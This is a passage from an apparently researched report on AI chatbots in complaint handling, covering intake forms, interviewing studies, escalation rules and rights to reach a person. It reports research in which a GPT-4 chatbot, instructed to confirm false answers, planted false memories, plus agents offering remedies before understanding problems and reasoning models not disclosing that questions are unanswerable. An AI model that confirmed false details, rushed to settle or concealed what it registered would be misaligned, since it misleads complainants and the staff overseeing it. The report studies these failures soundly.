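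If she leaves, her complaint is over. This is a decision point because she had grounds to contest that result. Her two abandoned calls were arguably an attempt to resolve the problem. But nobody at the office decided anything, and the staff may not know that she tried. The rule is sensible, because a supplier can often fix a problem faster than an ombudsman. EWOSA's form is also better for her than one that closes when she answers no.

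Exceptions can disappear in the same way. Energy and Water Ombudsman WA, the equivalent office in Western Australia, has a 12-month limit like the local government ombudsman's, but might make an exception for "special reasons". If a form asked only whether the 12 months had passed and turned away everyone who said yes, the office would never learn whether any of them had special reasons.

An office can avoid this by asking for the facts and applying the rule afterwards. If the question on the form were "What have you done so far to sort this out with your supplier?", the woman would mention the two calls, and a member of staff could judge whether they count. Reading the answers takes time, so a busy office might automate the referral only for people who say they haven't tried at all.

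Using an LLM to screen people in conversation adds another risk, because the model generates the wording and may produce leading questions. Asked "It sounds as though you haven't spoken to your supplier yet?", someone who is tired of explaining may just agree. A chatbot that explains what an office can look at, like the one from the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, could put people off even earlier, before there is a complaint to record. Staff could check for this by reading a sample of the conversations that didn't lead to a complaint.

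### How strongly a chatbot can plant an error

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how far an AI interviewer could change what adults remembered. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and split them into four groups of 50. One group took a memory test without being questioned first. The other three answered 25 yes-or-no questions before the test, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera where "the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

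One group answered the questions on an online form, and another answered them in a chat with a scripted bot. The last group used a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on their answers. The researchers then counted how often people reported the five false details as true.

| Group | False details accepted the same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
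| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The researchers wrote the misleading questions and instructed GPT-4 to say that false answers matched the evidence and to dispute correct ones. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. The results therefore show how strongly a chatbot set up to mislead can implant an error, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would.

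The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the form did, so the chat format may matter little by itself. The GPT-4 chatbot seems to have misled people more because it commented on their answers. The gap in errors between the GPT-4 and form groups shrank from about 15 percentage points to 8 within a week, mainly because the form group's errors rose. Errors nearly doubled even among people who had faced no misleading questions beforehand. The memory test itself asked about things like the tattoo, so taking it once may have planted the idea.

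Complaint chatbots are unlikely to be instructed to confirm false details, but many are built to sound sympathetic, which can have a similar effect. A chatbot that says "I'm so sorry the engineer fitted a faulty meter" is stating two things the woman didn't say, on behalf of an organisation that might be expected to know. The comparison is limited because she lived through these events over months and can check her memory against her bills, whereas the participants saw a short video once.

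### Chatbots that helped people remember

Careful questioning by software can also improve an account. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting Victim and Witness Statement*, tested a chatbot based on the cognitive interview, a method police use to help witnesses remember by asking them to picture the scene again and then report everything, however trivial. The chatbot followed a script rather than using an LLM. It picked keywords out of the answers, so if a participant mentioned Mike, it would ask them to say more about him.

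The 127 adults in the study watched a video in which a man hints to a woman at work that going on a date with him would help her get promoted. They then reported the incident as if it had happened to them. People who used the keyword chatbot recalled an average of 17.9 of 51 details, compared with 14.2 for people who got a single open question. But the keyword chatbot's result did not differ significantly from those of a fixed questionnaire (16.7) or a chatbot with generic follow-up questions (15.8).

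The keyword chatbot's users gave an average of 4.1 additional descriptive details, such as what people looked like, about twice as many as users of any other tool. They made 1.5 mistakes on average, while the questionnaire's users made 2.4, twice as many as people who answered only the open question. Asking people about things they have already mentioned therefore seems a fairly safe way to get more detail.

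A company paid for the study on behalf of Spot, a chatbot for reporting harassment that one of the researchers co-created. The researchers excluded 33 people who had misunderstood the task or answered the first question with only one sentence. Many real complainants write one sentence, and they most need a good follow-up. The study did not include a human interviewer, so it can't show whether a person would have done better or whether people would tell a machine things they would keep from a person.

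The timing of an account may matter as much as how someone asks for it. Dando and Adam, in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), showed 90 adults a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them gave a short account to an interviewer in person, a third gave one to a chatbot with preset questions, and the rest gave none. A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone in person. Those who had first used the chatbot recalled 51% of the 111 details, those who had first spoken to an interviewer 47%, and those who had given no early account 34%.

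The difference between the two early-account groups was not significant, so the benefit came from giving an early account and not from the chatbot. But when the interviewer moved on to specific questions, people who had first talked to a person made fewer errors than the chatbot group, who did no better than people who had given no early account.

The woman's complaint may not reach an investigator for months, and by then she may have forgotten which day she rang. A form that takes her account on the day she decides to complain could preserve some of those details, although a week-long experiment can't show how long that benefit would last. EWOSA's complaint portal, also called *Submit a complaint*, makes this harder because she loses everything she has typed if she leaves the four-step form to look for an old bill.

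### Models that write their own questions

Neither of those chatbots had to choose its own questions. Researchers in Finland, China and Japan have tested LLMs that do, to see whether they could help people interview children who may have been abused. The interviewer in an electricity complaint also has to find out what happened without suggesting an answer, though the two situations are very different.

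In Sun and colleagues' study, 78 children aged six to eight watched a short video of a man and a child. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, wrote the questions for 40 of the children, and an assistant read them out. Untrained university students interviewed the other 38. Both the model and the students had been told to try always to use open questions, but 63% of the model's questions and 58% of the students' were closed.

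The model asked fewer than half as many questions as the students and still drew out about as many different correct details. It drew out fewer false details overall, but not significantly fewer per question, so its main advantage may have been that it stopped sooner. The students asked more repetitive or irrelevant questions.

Open questions, together with those using words such as "what" and "when", produced more correct details than other questions, but also more incorrect ones. The researchers had predicted more correct details and fewer incorrect ones. Each of these questions brought out 1.58 correct details and 0.18 incorrect ones on average, compared with 0.97 and 0.12 for the other questions. The proportion of mistakes was about the same, so open questions get fuller answers but not necessarily more accurate ones.

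A model that writes good single questions may still interview poorly. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4 interview simulated children for about ten minutes each. It asked an average of 8.7 recommended questions and 17.7 poor ones per interview, while psychologists and police officers who had received feedback on their technique asked 18.8 recommended questions and 6.8 poor ones. Of the nine facts each simulated child could reveal, these professionals obtained an average of 5.4 and GPT-4 obtained 1.6. Professionals without feedback obtained 3.1, which was not significantly more than GPT-4.

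The researchers then gave GPT-4 written excerpts from interviews and asked it to write only the next question. This time 68% of its questions were open invitations to say more, compared with 5% of those written by people with a background in psychology.

The transcripts suggest why the live interviews went worse. When a simulated child mentioned liking a cartoon, GPT-4 asked about the cartoon, and the conversation moved on to penguins. When a child said "I don't know", GPT-4 tended to drop the subject. The woman in Adelaide might go from the meter to the insulin, then to the ex-husband whose name is still on the account. A model that politely followed each change of subject could produce a long, friendly transcript without ever getting the date of the meter visit.

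*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) tested the opening conversation separately from the questions about the event. Children recalled the event more accurately when an LLM, rather than a human, led the opening conversation before standard memory questions. When the LLM wrote the memory questions, it used fewer open prompts than trained interviewers. Each of its questions drew out more correct details, but also more errors about central parts of the event. In a complaint, the central part is usually the allegation, where an error does the most harm.

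GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models. Current models follow instructions much better and would probably ask more open questions and stay on topic for longer, but these experiments can't show whether they would also avoid errors about the central events.

### Offering a remedy too soon

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that looked directly at complaints and included some newer models. Its benchmark, ServiceBench, contains 2,500 simulated complaints based on real ones that customers posted on X about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. The simulated customer is given the whole story but starts by telling only part of it, and what it reveals next depends on the agent's replies. GPT-5 scores the conversation from one to five on how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and whether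 the remedy was appropriate.

Agents often offered compensation before they understood the problem. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the story. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best performers, made its first offer within two replies in 79% of conversations. The published timings cover only three models, not including GPT-5. Agents given the full story at the start scored higher on all three measures and offered somewhat more money, which suggests that some early offers were too low.

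A supplier's chatbot that behaved this way might offer the woman $50 off her bill before it learned about the insulin or the meter. She might well accept, and the chatbot would seem to have done its job. In one of the tests, GPT-5 got the customer's agreement in 97.5% of conversations but scored only 3.45 out of 5 for how it handled them. A company that judged its chatbot by how many customers accepted its offers would miss the problem.

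When the researchers gave GPT-5 a standard written procedure to follow, its score rose from 3.45 to 3.92. Giving it sample cases instead raised the score to 3.67. With both, it scored only 3.58, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did worse with both than with the procedure alone. Ng and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble reconciling specific examples with general instructions.

Agents tended not to take the initiative with passive customers and sometimes gave in too easily to aggressive ones. This should concern complaint bodies, because people who give short, hesitant answers may have the strongest complaints.

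The scores should be treated with some caution. GPT-5 was both one of the models tested and the main judge, although the researchers checked the rankings with three other models and compared the scoring with human ratings. They didn't test human staff on the same complaints, and stronger models have since come out. An ombudsman's chatbot also can't offer refunds, so its equivalent shortcut might be to settle on a category, such as "high bill", and stop asking questions.

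### The South Australian form

EWOSA uses AI to ask follow-up questions of complainants who use its online form and to suggest improvements where their information is unclear, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. Staff remain responsible for assessments and decisions. The statement includes no examples of the prompts and doesn't specify whether the office keeps complainants' original wording.

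A follow-up question lets the woman answer in her own words, while a suggested improvement may give her new wording to approve. Suppose the form offered her this version: "My electricity bills have doubled since my meter was replaced. I contacted my provider but the issue was not resolved. I have received a disconnection warning."

The account reads better than what she wrote, and an investigator could start work on it. But she never said that anyone replaced the meter. "The issue was not resolved" could describe a long conversation with the supplier, when nobody answered the phone. The account also leaves out the insulin, which makes the complaint urgent.

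Correcting her spelling or putting events in date order wouldn't normally change the complaint. A suggestion changes the complaint if it alters what she alleges, how sure she is, what harm she fears or what she wants. One way to check is to imagine the supplier's reply to each version. The supplier could truthfully answer the improved version by saying it had not replaced her meter, but that reply would make no sense as an answer to what she wrote.

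She would probably accept the suggestion anyway, because it comes from the office that will handle her complaint, sounds more official than her own version, and takes more effort to correct than to accept. The suggestion works like a leading question. It is also awkward for an impartial body to help word one side's case, and a supplier could fairly object if the AI made an allegation stronger.

Suggestions can still help someone whose unclear complaint would otherwise be delayed, but an office can give that help in other ways. Ombudsman Western Australia's *Using AI to write complaints* (2026) invites anyone who needs help to phone. A good officer on the phone would also rephrase what the woman said, but would hear her hesitate at "replaced" and could ask why.

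One of Barnet Council's suggested prompts includes the instruction "Only use information provided." That should stop the model from adding the replaced meter, but it could still omit the insulin, so a prompt also needs an instruction not to leave anything out.

Other offices rely on questions and leave the wording alone. Ireland's Office of the Ombudsman tells people in its *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* that the best information they can give is their answers, in their own words, to the specific questions on its web form. Ombudsman Western Australia puts "Tell us what happened in your own words" at the top of its form. Its suggested message for unclear complaints is weaker because it begins by telling people that they may have used AI. This is a guess, and someone who wrote every word may feel insulted and not reply. The rest of the message asks them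 to explain the problem and the outcome they want, and it works well without that opening.

### Rules for questioning

These rules apply whether a person or an AI asks the questions, except where they concern how to set up the AI.

1. Take the complainant's account first and save it before asking anything. Dando and Adam's results favour an early account, and the saved version shows what the woman wrote before anyone prompted her.
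2. Follow up on what she has already said. "You wrote that you got nowhere. What happened when you rang?" is better than a general request for more information. Closed questions are fine for things she is bound to know, such as whether the power is on.
3. Ask one thing at a time, and don't introduce facts. The visitor remains "the man who came about the meter" until she says who he was.
4. Don't tell her that an answer is right or fits the evidence. "Thank you" is enough. Chan and colleagues' experiment supports this rule most directly, because the GPT-4 chatbot misled people more than a scripted one that asked the same questions.
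5. Give the AI a short list of what to find out. Here it might include the date of the visit, what the man did, the bills before and after, and whether anyone at home depends on the power supply. A list gives the model something to return to when she changes the subject. Järvilehto and colleagues found that long, detailed instructions led to long, muddled questions. The evidence for this rule comes mainly from simulations, so an office should try its list on closed complaints first.
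6. Don't offer a remedy or choose a category until she has answered the questions on the list or said that she doesn't know. The insulin is an exception, because a risk to someone's health is a reason to stop the questions and bring in a person.
7. Turn suggested improvements into questions. The form should ask "What did the man do to the meter?" and not offer her "since my meter was replaced". None of these studies tested suggested rewrites, so this rule relies on what they found about leading questions.
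8. Don't let a yes or no end a complaint. Next to every screening question there should be space to explain, and a member of staff should read what people write there before the office turns anyone away.

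## When the AI should stop and hand over

Handing over to a person is only one way an AI can stop. Suppose the woman in Adelaide whose bills doubled is talking to her electricity supplier's chatbot. The chatbot might decline to tell her whether the supplier has broken the law, but keep helping with the rest of her complaint. It might pause until she sends a copy of her last bill. It might hand her over to a person, who takes on the open complaint with the record so far. Or it might close the complaint.

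### Closing a complaint and handing it over

Closing a complaint is a decision point because it ends the complaint, but a proper handover isn't one. The complainant keeps her place in the queue, the person who takes over has everything she told the chatbot, and every outcome is still open. She may not want to talk to a person, especially if she typed something embarrassing, but that objection wouldn't be about the result, timing or scope of her complaint.

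When an AI declines or pauses a complaint, it can end up closing it. "I can't help with meter complaints" ends the matter for someone who doesn't know who else to ask, and a pause ends it if a deadline runs out in the meantime. Spain's customer service law (BOE, 2025) gives customers at least ten working days to complete an incomplete complaint. If they don't, the complaint counts as resolved. A company that blames the customer for missing the deadline has to prove that the customer was at fault and that it warned them what would happen. This would help someone who never received the warning, but perhaps not someone who was too ill to read it.

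A chatbot can also appear to hand over a complaint when nobody has taken it on. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written company policies into rules that software can check, counts a reply as a handover if it transfers the customer to a live agent, opens a ticket that a person will handle, or tells the customer that a person will get in touch. Giving out a phone number, an email address or a general support link doesn't count, and it leaves the customer with nobody working on the complaint.

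A bad handover can do as much harm as closing the complaint. If the supplier loses the record, the complainant has to tell her story again, and she may leave out her son's insulin because she thinks the supplier already knows about it. Small differences between her two accounts may make her look unreliable. If she goes to the back of the queue, she waits longer than someone who never used the chatbot. If the supplier dates her complaint from the handover, it may count as late even though she made it in time. A handover like this is a decision point because it affects the timing or scope of her complaint.

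*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an AI should pass on with a case: the original request word for word, a summary of what it has tried, the reason for the handover, enough of its working state to avoid starting over, and any suggested next steps, labelled as suggestions. A complaint body should add the date of first contact.

Companies have sometimes had a financial reason to transfer callers without briefing the next agent. A briefing between two human agents takes up both people's time, and *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical model of such transfers, includes a case in which the firm always saves money by skipping it. But software can send the whole conversation to the next agent at almost no cost, so a company has little excuse for making the caller start again.

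### A rule based on cost

Handing over every case would defeat the purpose of using AI, so an office needs a way to choose which cases to hand over. The simplest rule is to hand over when the chance of mishandling the next step, multiplied by the resulting harm, is greater than the burden of the handover. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this rule minimizes the expected total of harm and handover burden if the AI's estimate of its own accuracy is right.

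Suppose a handover costs £8 in staff time. In a dispute over a £50 refund, the break-even chance of error is 8 divided by 50, or 16%, so the AI should carry on if it is at least 84% likely to get the step right. Now suppose someone complaining about a care home mentions that a carer has been hitting her, and the office values the harm of mishandling this at £20,000. The break-even chance of error is then 8 divided by 20,000, or 0.04%, so the AI would have to be at least 99.96% likely to get the step right.

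No office could establish from a model's own confidence that its error rate was below 0.04%. To be 95% sure of that, the office would have to watch the model handle about 7,500 disclosures without a mistake. *READY or Not* (2026) found that a confidence threshold chosen to hit a target on one sample of cases tends to fail a stricter test on new ones. The paper's solution was to aim five percentage points above the target, which is impossible when the target is 99.96%. The office therefore needs a fixed rule that sends every such disclosure to a person, however confident the model is.

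The calculation so far assumes that the person who takes over never makes mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which is about junior AI agents passing work to senior ones, drops that assumption. If staff mishandle 5% of refund disputes, handing over is worthwhile only when the AI's chance of error is above 21%. If staff mishandle 1% of abuse disclosures, the threshold for those rises from 0.04% to 1.04%. Even the higher threshold is hard to meet, because the office would have to show that the AI was no more than 0.04 percentage points worse than its staff, which would take hundreds of thousands of cases. Few offices know how often their staff mishandle disclosures.

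The result also depends on whose losses are counted, because the supplier pays the £8 but the customer loses the £50. A supplier that counted only its own money would treat a wrongly refused refund as a saving and would never hand the case over.

### How well models judge when to stop

The rule depends on how well the AI can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions. The models should have declined to answer many of these, for example because they rested on a false premise or left out something essential. "Am I too late to complain?" is one such question if the person hasn't given any dates. Larger models were little better at declining than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average.

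This may be partly habit. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often register internally that a question has no answer, but don't tell the user. If habit is part of the problem, better training could help, and models released since 2025 may already do better. Still, a model that declines well isn't necessarily good at handing over, since an honest "I can't answer that" can leave the complainant stuck.

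DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju more directly measured how models choose between acting and handing over. They gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic, and told the models how accurate a simple prediction would be in similar cases. Each model made its own prediction, then either acted on it or passed the decision to a person.

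The models had widely different thresholds for handing over, and size didn't explain the differences. GPT-5-mini tended to act unless the stated accuracy fell below about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to hand over unless it was above 91%. If these thresholds carried over to the £50 refund, where the break-even point is 84%, GPT-5-mini would keep many disputes it should pass on, and GPT-5-nano would pass on some it should keep. An office that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano could hand over many more disputes without changing its policy.

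When the models were not given the accuracy figure, they overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. Some of their errors did not show up in the averages. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were 38 points too low on some groups of cases and 27 points too high on others.

Instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%, when it was told that a mistake would cost four times as much as a handover and was allowed to reason for longer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a small model to work out the costs explicitly, and it chose correctly in almost every test. When it wasn't given an accuracy figure, it made figures up and was right about 84% of the time. Complaints don't come with accuracy figures, and none of the test cases were complaints, so an office would have to test its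 own model on its own closed files.

### Harms that should not have a price

Many people would object to putting a cost of £20,000, or any figure, on mishandling a disclosure of abuse. If each handover costs £8, that figure means an office breaks even when it mishandles one disclosure for every 2,500 handovers it avoids. The woman in the care home gets none of the money saved, and nobody asked her whether the exchange was fair.

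The usual reply is that an office with limited staff makes this trade-off anyway, because an hour spent on one complaint is unavailable for another, and refusing to quantify the trade-off doesn't create more hours. This is true, but it doesn't settle how the office should treat a clear disclosure. Both those who quantify the trade-off and those who refuse to would send a clear disclosure to a person every time.

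Supporters and opponents of pricing missed disclosures disagree about faint signs. Suppose an office flags every message that mentions a bruise, and one in 10,000 turns out to be about abuse. Finding that one costs £80,000 in handovers, which is too much if a missed disclosure is priced at £20,000. Someone who rejects pricing would have to either justify stopping there or keep going to ever fainter signs. A sensible compromise is to define the trigger by what the complainant has written, publish it, and have a manager review both the false alarms and a sample of the conversations that didn't set it off. The sample matters because a fixed rule only removes the model's discretion about what to do once it notices a disclosure, and it can still miss one.

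### Five fixed triggers

Danger to a person is the clearest reason to hand over, because the harm can be severe and irreversible. A simple word search would raise false alarms, since people write that a bill is killing them. It would also miss "my son's insulin is in the fridge", which contains no alarming word. A false alarm takes a member of staff a minute or two, so the office should err towards handing over and put these cases ahead of the ordinary queue. The chatbot should give the emergency number straight away, without waiting for staff.

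Anyone who asks for a human should get one without having to give a reason. Many people will then ask immediately, including some whose question the chatbot could have answered in seconds, and the queue will grow for everyone. Some designers therefore make a handover harder to trigger. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system in which the software tracks requests for a person and fixed rules determine whether a handover is appropriate. This avoids misreading "your agent was rude" as a request for an agent, but rules that block clear requests defeat the purpose of the trigger. A separate line for urgent cases is a better answer to long queues. Shy or deferential people may never ask, so the office should also hand over after the chatbot has failed to understand them two or three times.

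The AI should hand over allegations against the body running the system because they raise a problem of impartiality. An ombudsman can apply this trigger broadly because few of the complaints it receives are about itself. At a council or a supplier, nearly every complaint is about the organisation, so a broad trigger would send almost everything to a person. There, the trigger should cover only allegations about the complaints process, the staff who run it and the chatbot. A chatbot could easily mistake "Your website told me I was too late" for a question about time limits, and might repeat the advice being complained about. The case also has to go to someone the complaint isn't about.

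Almost every complaint has a legal deadline, so the deadline trigger should apply only when one is close, perhaps within a month. The greater risk is that the software fails to detect the deadline at all. The man who was ignored at reception had six months to bring a discrimination claim, but software that labelled his complaint "service quality" might not check for that deadline. The trigger should therefore use the dates and his full account, whatever label the complaint has. The person who takes over can't extend the deadline, but can tell him that one may apply and where to get advice.

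Signs of incapacity are the hardest to define. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and someone may be able to make one decision but not another. Repeated contradictions about what the complainant wants, or answers that seem to come from someone else, are better signs than bad spelling, short answers or muddled grammar. Software that relied on spelling, length or grammar would mostly flag people who are tired, disabled or writing in a second language, and could insult them. It would also miss people whose own chatbot had tidied up a confused letter. The handover should be an offer of help. The complaint should stay open, and the person who takes over should not assume that the software was right.

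### People who can't reach anyone

A handover trigger is useless if nobody is available to take over. In October 2026, 28 Belgian ombudsman services jointly warned that automated systems were shutting people out, according to The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026). Luc Tuerlinckx, the telecoms ombudsman, said callers were "regularly trapped in an endless AI loop" and never reached a person. Cynthia Van der Linden, who chairs the consumer ombudsman service, said customers struggled to find a phone number and, when they called, were often sent back to the online form they had started with.

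The services received more than 117,000 questions and complaints in 2025, nearly 10,000 more than the year before. These cover every subject, so they don't show how many people got stuck with a chatbot. Even a count of chatbot complaints would miss many of these people, since the services warned that people often give up. A poll of more than 10,000 people by the Dutch consumer association, the Consumentenbond, gives more direct evidence. Seven in ten of those who had used a chatbot got no answer to their question, and many then found it difficult or impossible to reach an employee, according to Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026). However, the poll was about customer service in general, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to take part.

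Legal rights to reach a person are growing but remain incomplete. Since the start of 2026, Belgian federal departments have had to offer a phone line, a postal address and a service counter. The requirement doesn't cover banks, shops or phone companies, although consumer matters made up 60% of the ombudsman services' cases. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) noted that EU consumers had no general right to insist on a human, and the planned Digital Fairness Act might or might not create one.

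Spain's law goes furthest. It lets customers ask for a person at any point in a chatbot conversation, and companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. A customer who is unhappy with the first person can ask for a supervisor, and the company can't cut off a call because the wait has been long. The law applies to suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and transport, to large companies in other sectors, and to central government, though banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first.

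The law also covers what happens after the handover. The company must give each complaint a reference number and, on request, a receipt recording what the customer said and when. It generally can't cut off a continuing service over the matter in dispute until it has answered the complaint with reasons, which might matter more to the woman in Adelaide than any conversation. But the BOE text doesn't expressly require the person who answers to have read the chatbot conversation, so a company could meet the three-minute requirement and still make customers repeat their complaint.

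It is too early to know whether the law works. Companies' one-year period to adapt ends on 28 December 2026, as Salvador (2026) reminded them in October in *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*.

On 30 November 2026, the Dutch consumer and data protection regulators published draft guidance under which a chatbot must always offer a route to an employee, and should transfer people after it has failed to understand them a few times. Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026) reports that questions involving illness, debt, death or divorce should go straight to a person. This covers more cases than a rule triggered only by danger, and it would sometimes be a nuisance, since someone cancelling a dead parent's magazine subscription may prefer a short form to a conversation. At an energy supplier, though, debt is often the reason a household is about to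 lose its power. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) reports the regulators' warning that problems can pile up for people in debt who get no clear answer about a bill or a benefit.

The guidance isn't binding, although it draws on laws that are. The regulators are taking comments until 11 January 2027. Even binding rules don't guarantee compliance. Dutch companies have had to display a phone number and email address on their websites since May 2022, and the Consumentenbond says many still don't.

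American proposals have mostly concerned phone calls, and the two described here give callers no enforceable rights. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates financial firms, announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button. In 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request.

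## When a person must hear the complaint

A customer who asks for a person may reach someone who sees her name and a three-line summary of what she told the chatbot, and who has a target of six minutes per call. That person may learn very little about what happened to her.

A human witness is a person who takes in the complainant's account in the complainant's own words, not from a summary, and can answer for having heard it. This means the complainant can find out who the person is and later ask what they understood. The witness doesn't need to have seen the events, and the term has no fixed legal meaning.

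### Reviewers, decision-makers, advocates and companions

| Role | What the person does | Do they take in the account at first hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Human witness | Hears or reads the complainant's own account and can answer for it | Always |
| Human reviewer | Checks what the AI produced | Only if they go back to the source record |
| Decision-maker | Settles the complaint and answers for the outcome | Not always, since some may rely on an accurate summary |
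| Advocate | Argues the complainant's case | Usually, but on the complainant's behalf |
| Companion | Supports a worker at a grievance hearing | Yes, but at the worker's side |

One person can have several of these roles. A manager who hears a worker's grievance in person and rules on it is both the human witness and the decision-maker. In larger offices, a case handler often talks to the complainant and an ombudsman decides from the file, so the ombudsman depends on the handler's notes.

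In Britain, the Employment Relations Act 1999 gives workers the right to bring a companion to a grievance hearing about a duty the employer owes them. The companion can be a colleague or a trade union official, and can put the worker's case, sum up and confer with the worker, but can't answer questions for them. The companion hears the worker's whole account but isn't accountable for how the employer interprets it.

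The right to bring a companion applies only when an employer requires or invites the worker to attend a hearing. If an employer collected the worker's account through a chatbot and never held a meeting, the right might not apply. The Acas Code calls for a meeting, however, so an employer who didn't hold one would be taking a legal risk.

### Same room, live call or full record

When they meet in person, the complainant and the listener can look at a photograph together, and the complainant can see whether the listener is paying attention. They can't do this by phone, but the listener can still ask what "got nowhere" means, and the complainant can tell from the question that the listener has missed something. Someone who only reads the full source record sees the complainant's words but can't discuss them with the complainant.

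Reading a complaint is still enough to make someone a human witness if it is in the complainant's own words and the reader can ask them follow-up questions. If reading didn't count, nobody could hear a complaint made by letter, and people who are deaf, stammer or write better than they speak would be worse off. Reading is a weaker substitute when a chatbot's questions shaped the account or AI drafted the complaint, because the reader can't easily tell which details mattered to the complainant. Listening to a recording of an AI interview helps with that, but by then it is too late for the listener to ask anything.

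It is harder to decide when an organisation owes someone a live conversation with a person. People who argue for a live conversation usually cite accuracy, accountability or dignity.

### Accuracy

According to the argument from accuracy, some complaints depend on whether to believe someone, and a person should hear these complaints because people can judge honesty better when they see and hear the speaker than when they read the same words.

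Research on lie detection gives little support to the claim about seeing and hearing. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 participants tried to tell lies from truths without special training or aids. Participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were better at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed tended to appear less honest, which could count against a complainant with a lot at stake. Most of these studies gave participants only a short statement from a stranger. An investigator who also has emails and shift records should do better, but mainly because of that evidence.

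English judges have become wary of demeanour too. In an asylum case in 2018, the Court of Appeal warned that it is usually unreliable, and often dangerous, to judge from witnesses' behaviour whether they are telling the truth. The risk is greater when the listener and the speaker come from different cultures.

SHRM's *The Human Oversight Imperative* argues that AI should not assess credibility, which depends on tone of voice, omissions and contradictions that emerge over time. The article draws on Jacqueline Schafer, whose company sells AI software that drafts investigation reports but leaves the conclusions to people, so the advice also fits her company's product. Omissions and contradictions are better evidence than tone, and a reader can find many of them in a transcript.

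A better version of the argument is that a live listener can ask about a gap in the account while the complainant still has the event in mind, then check the answer against other evidence. This is a good reason for a conversation, but it doesn't show that the listener must be human, because an AI can also ask follow-up questions. In the experiments on interviewing children, trained people did better than older models, but a better model could narrow or reverse that difference.

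### Accountability

A person must hear the complaint because complainants sometimes need to challenge how an organisation treated their account. That requires someone who can explain how they understood the account and who faces consequences for ignoring it. An AI can't reliably explain itself and faces no consequences.

One objection is that people can answer for a system without hearing every complaint it handles. A hospital is liable for a faulty scanner even if no manager looked at the scan. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman already accepts legal responsibility for any decision that AI makes alone. Naming a responsible individual can even make matters worse. If that person had ten minutes per case and no power to change the outcome, the organisation can still blame them for a failure of the system.

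This reply works for compensation but less well for finding out what went wrong. Suppose the man whom the hospital sent home by taxi wants to know whether anyone understood that he had told two nurses about his stairs. An organisation can accept liability without being able to answer him. A case handler who read his letter can say, "I saw that and didn't think it mattered," and the man can then dispute that judgement. The argument supports having a named person read or hear the account, at least where the facts are contested, but it doesn't require a meeting.

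### Dignity

An organisation that decides something important about a person's life should treat that person as someone with their own view of it. Supporters of a human hearing add that this requires a listener who can understand what the person went through. They argue that an AI can't do this because it has never lost a parent or feared a manager, and has nothing at stake in the conversation. They conclude that anyone with a serious complaint is owed a human listener, even if the listener wouldn't change the result.

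The weakest step in the argument is the claim about the listener's understanding. Most people would say that an official treated a complainant with respect if the official let her speak, dealt with each of her points and gave honest reasons, even if the official was tired, felt nothing for her and had lived a completely different life. If respect consists in how the organisation treats her, an AI might be able to provide much of it. Insisting on a human could also be disrespectful if it makes her wait six months.

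One argument for having a person hear a complaint is that an official has a duty to listen and can fail in it, while a chatbot has no such duty. An official who says "I'm sorry this happened to you" takes a position on what happened, but the same words from a chatbot commit nobody unless the organisation adopts them. This argument is persuasive for a complaint about a death or an assault, but it is hard to see what a person loses when software apologises for a late parcel.

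### Goldberg v. Kelly

In the US Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how the city stopped welfare payments. If a caseworker thought someone no longer qualified and a supervisor agreed, the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the case. The recipient could send a written statement but could not appear in person. Recipients could get a full hearing only after their payments had stopped.

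The US Supreme Court ruled that recipients must be able to put their case orally to the decision-maker and question witnesses against them before they lose the money. It noted that most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't get professional help. Even a good written statement doesn't let people adapt their argument to what the official seems to think important. Where honesty is at issue, the court called written statements "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision". It also refused to let the caseworker present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient.

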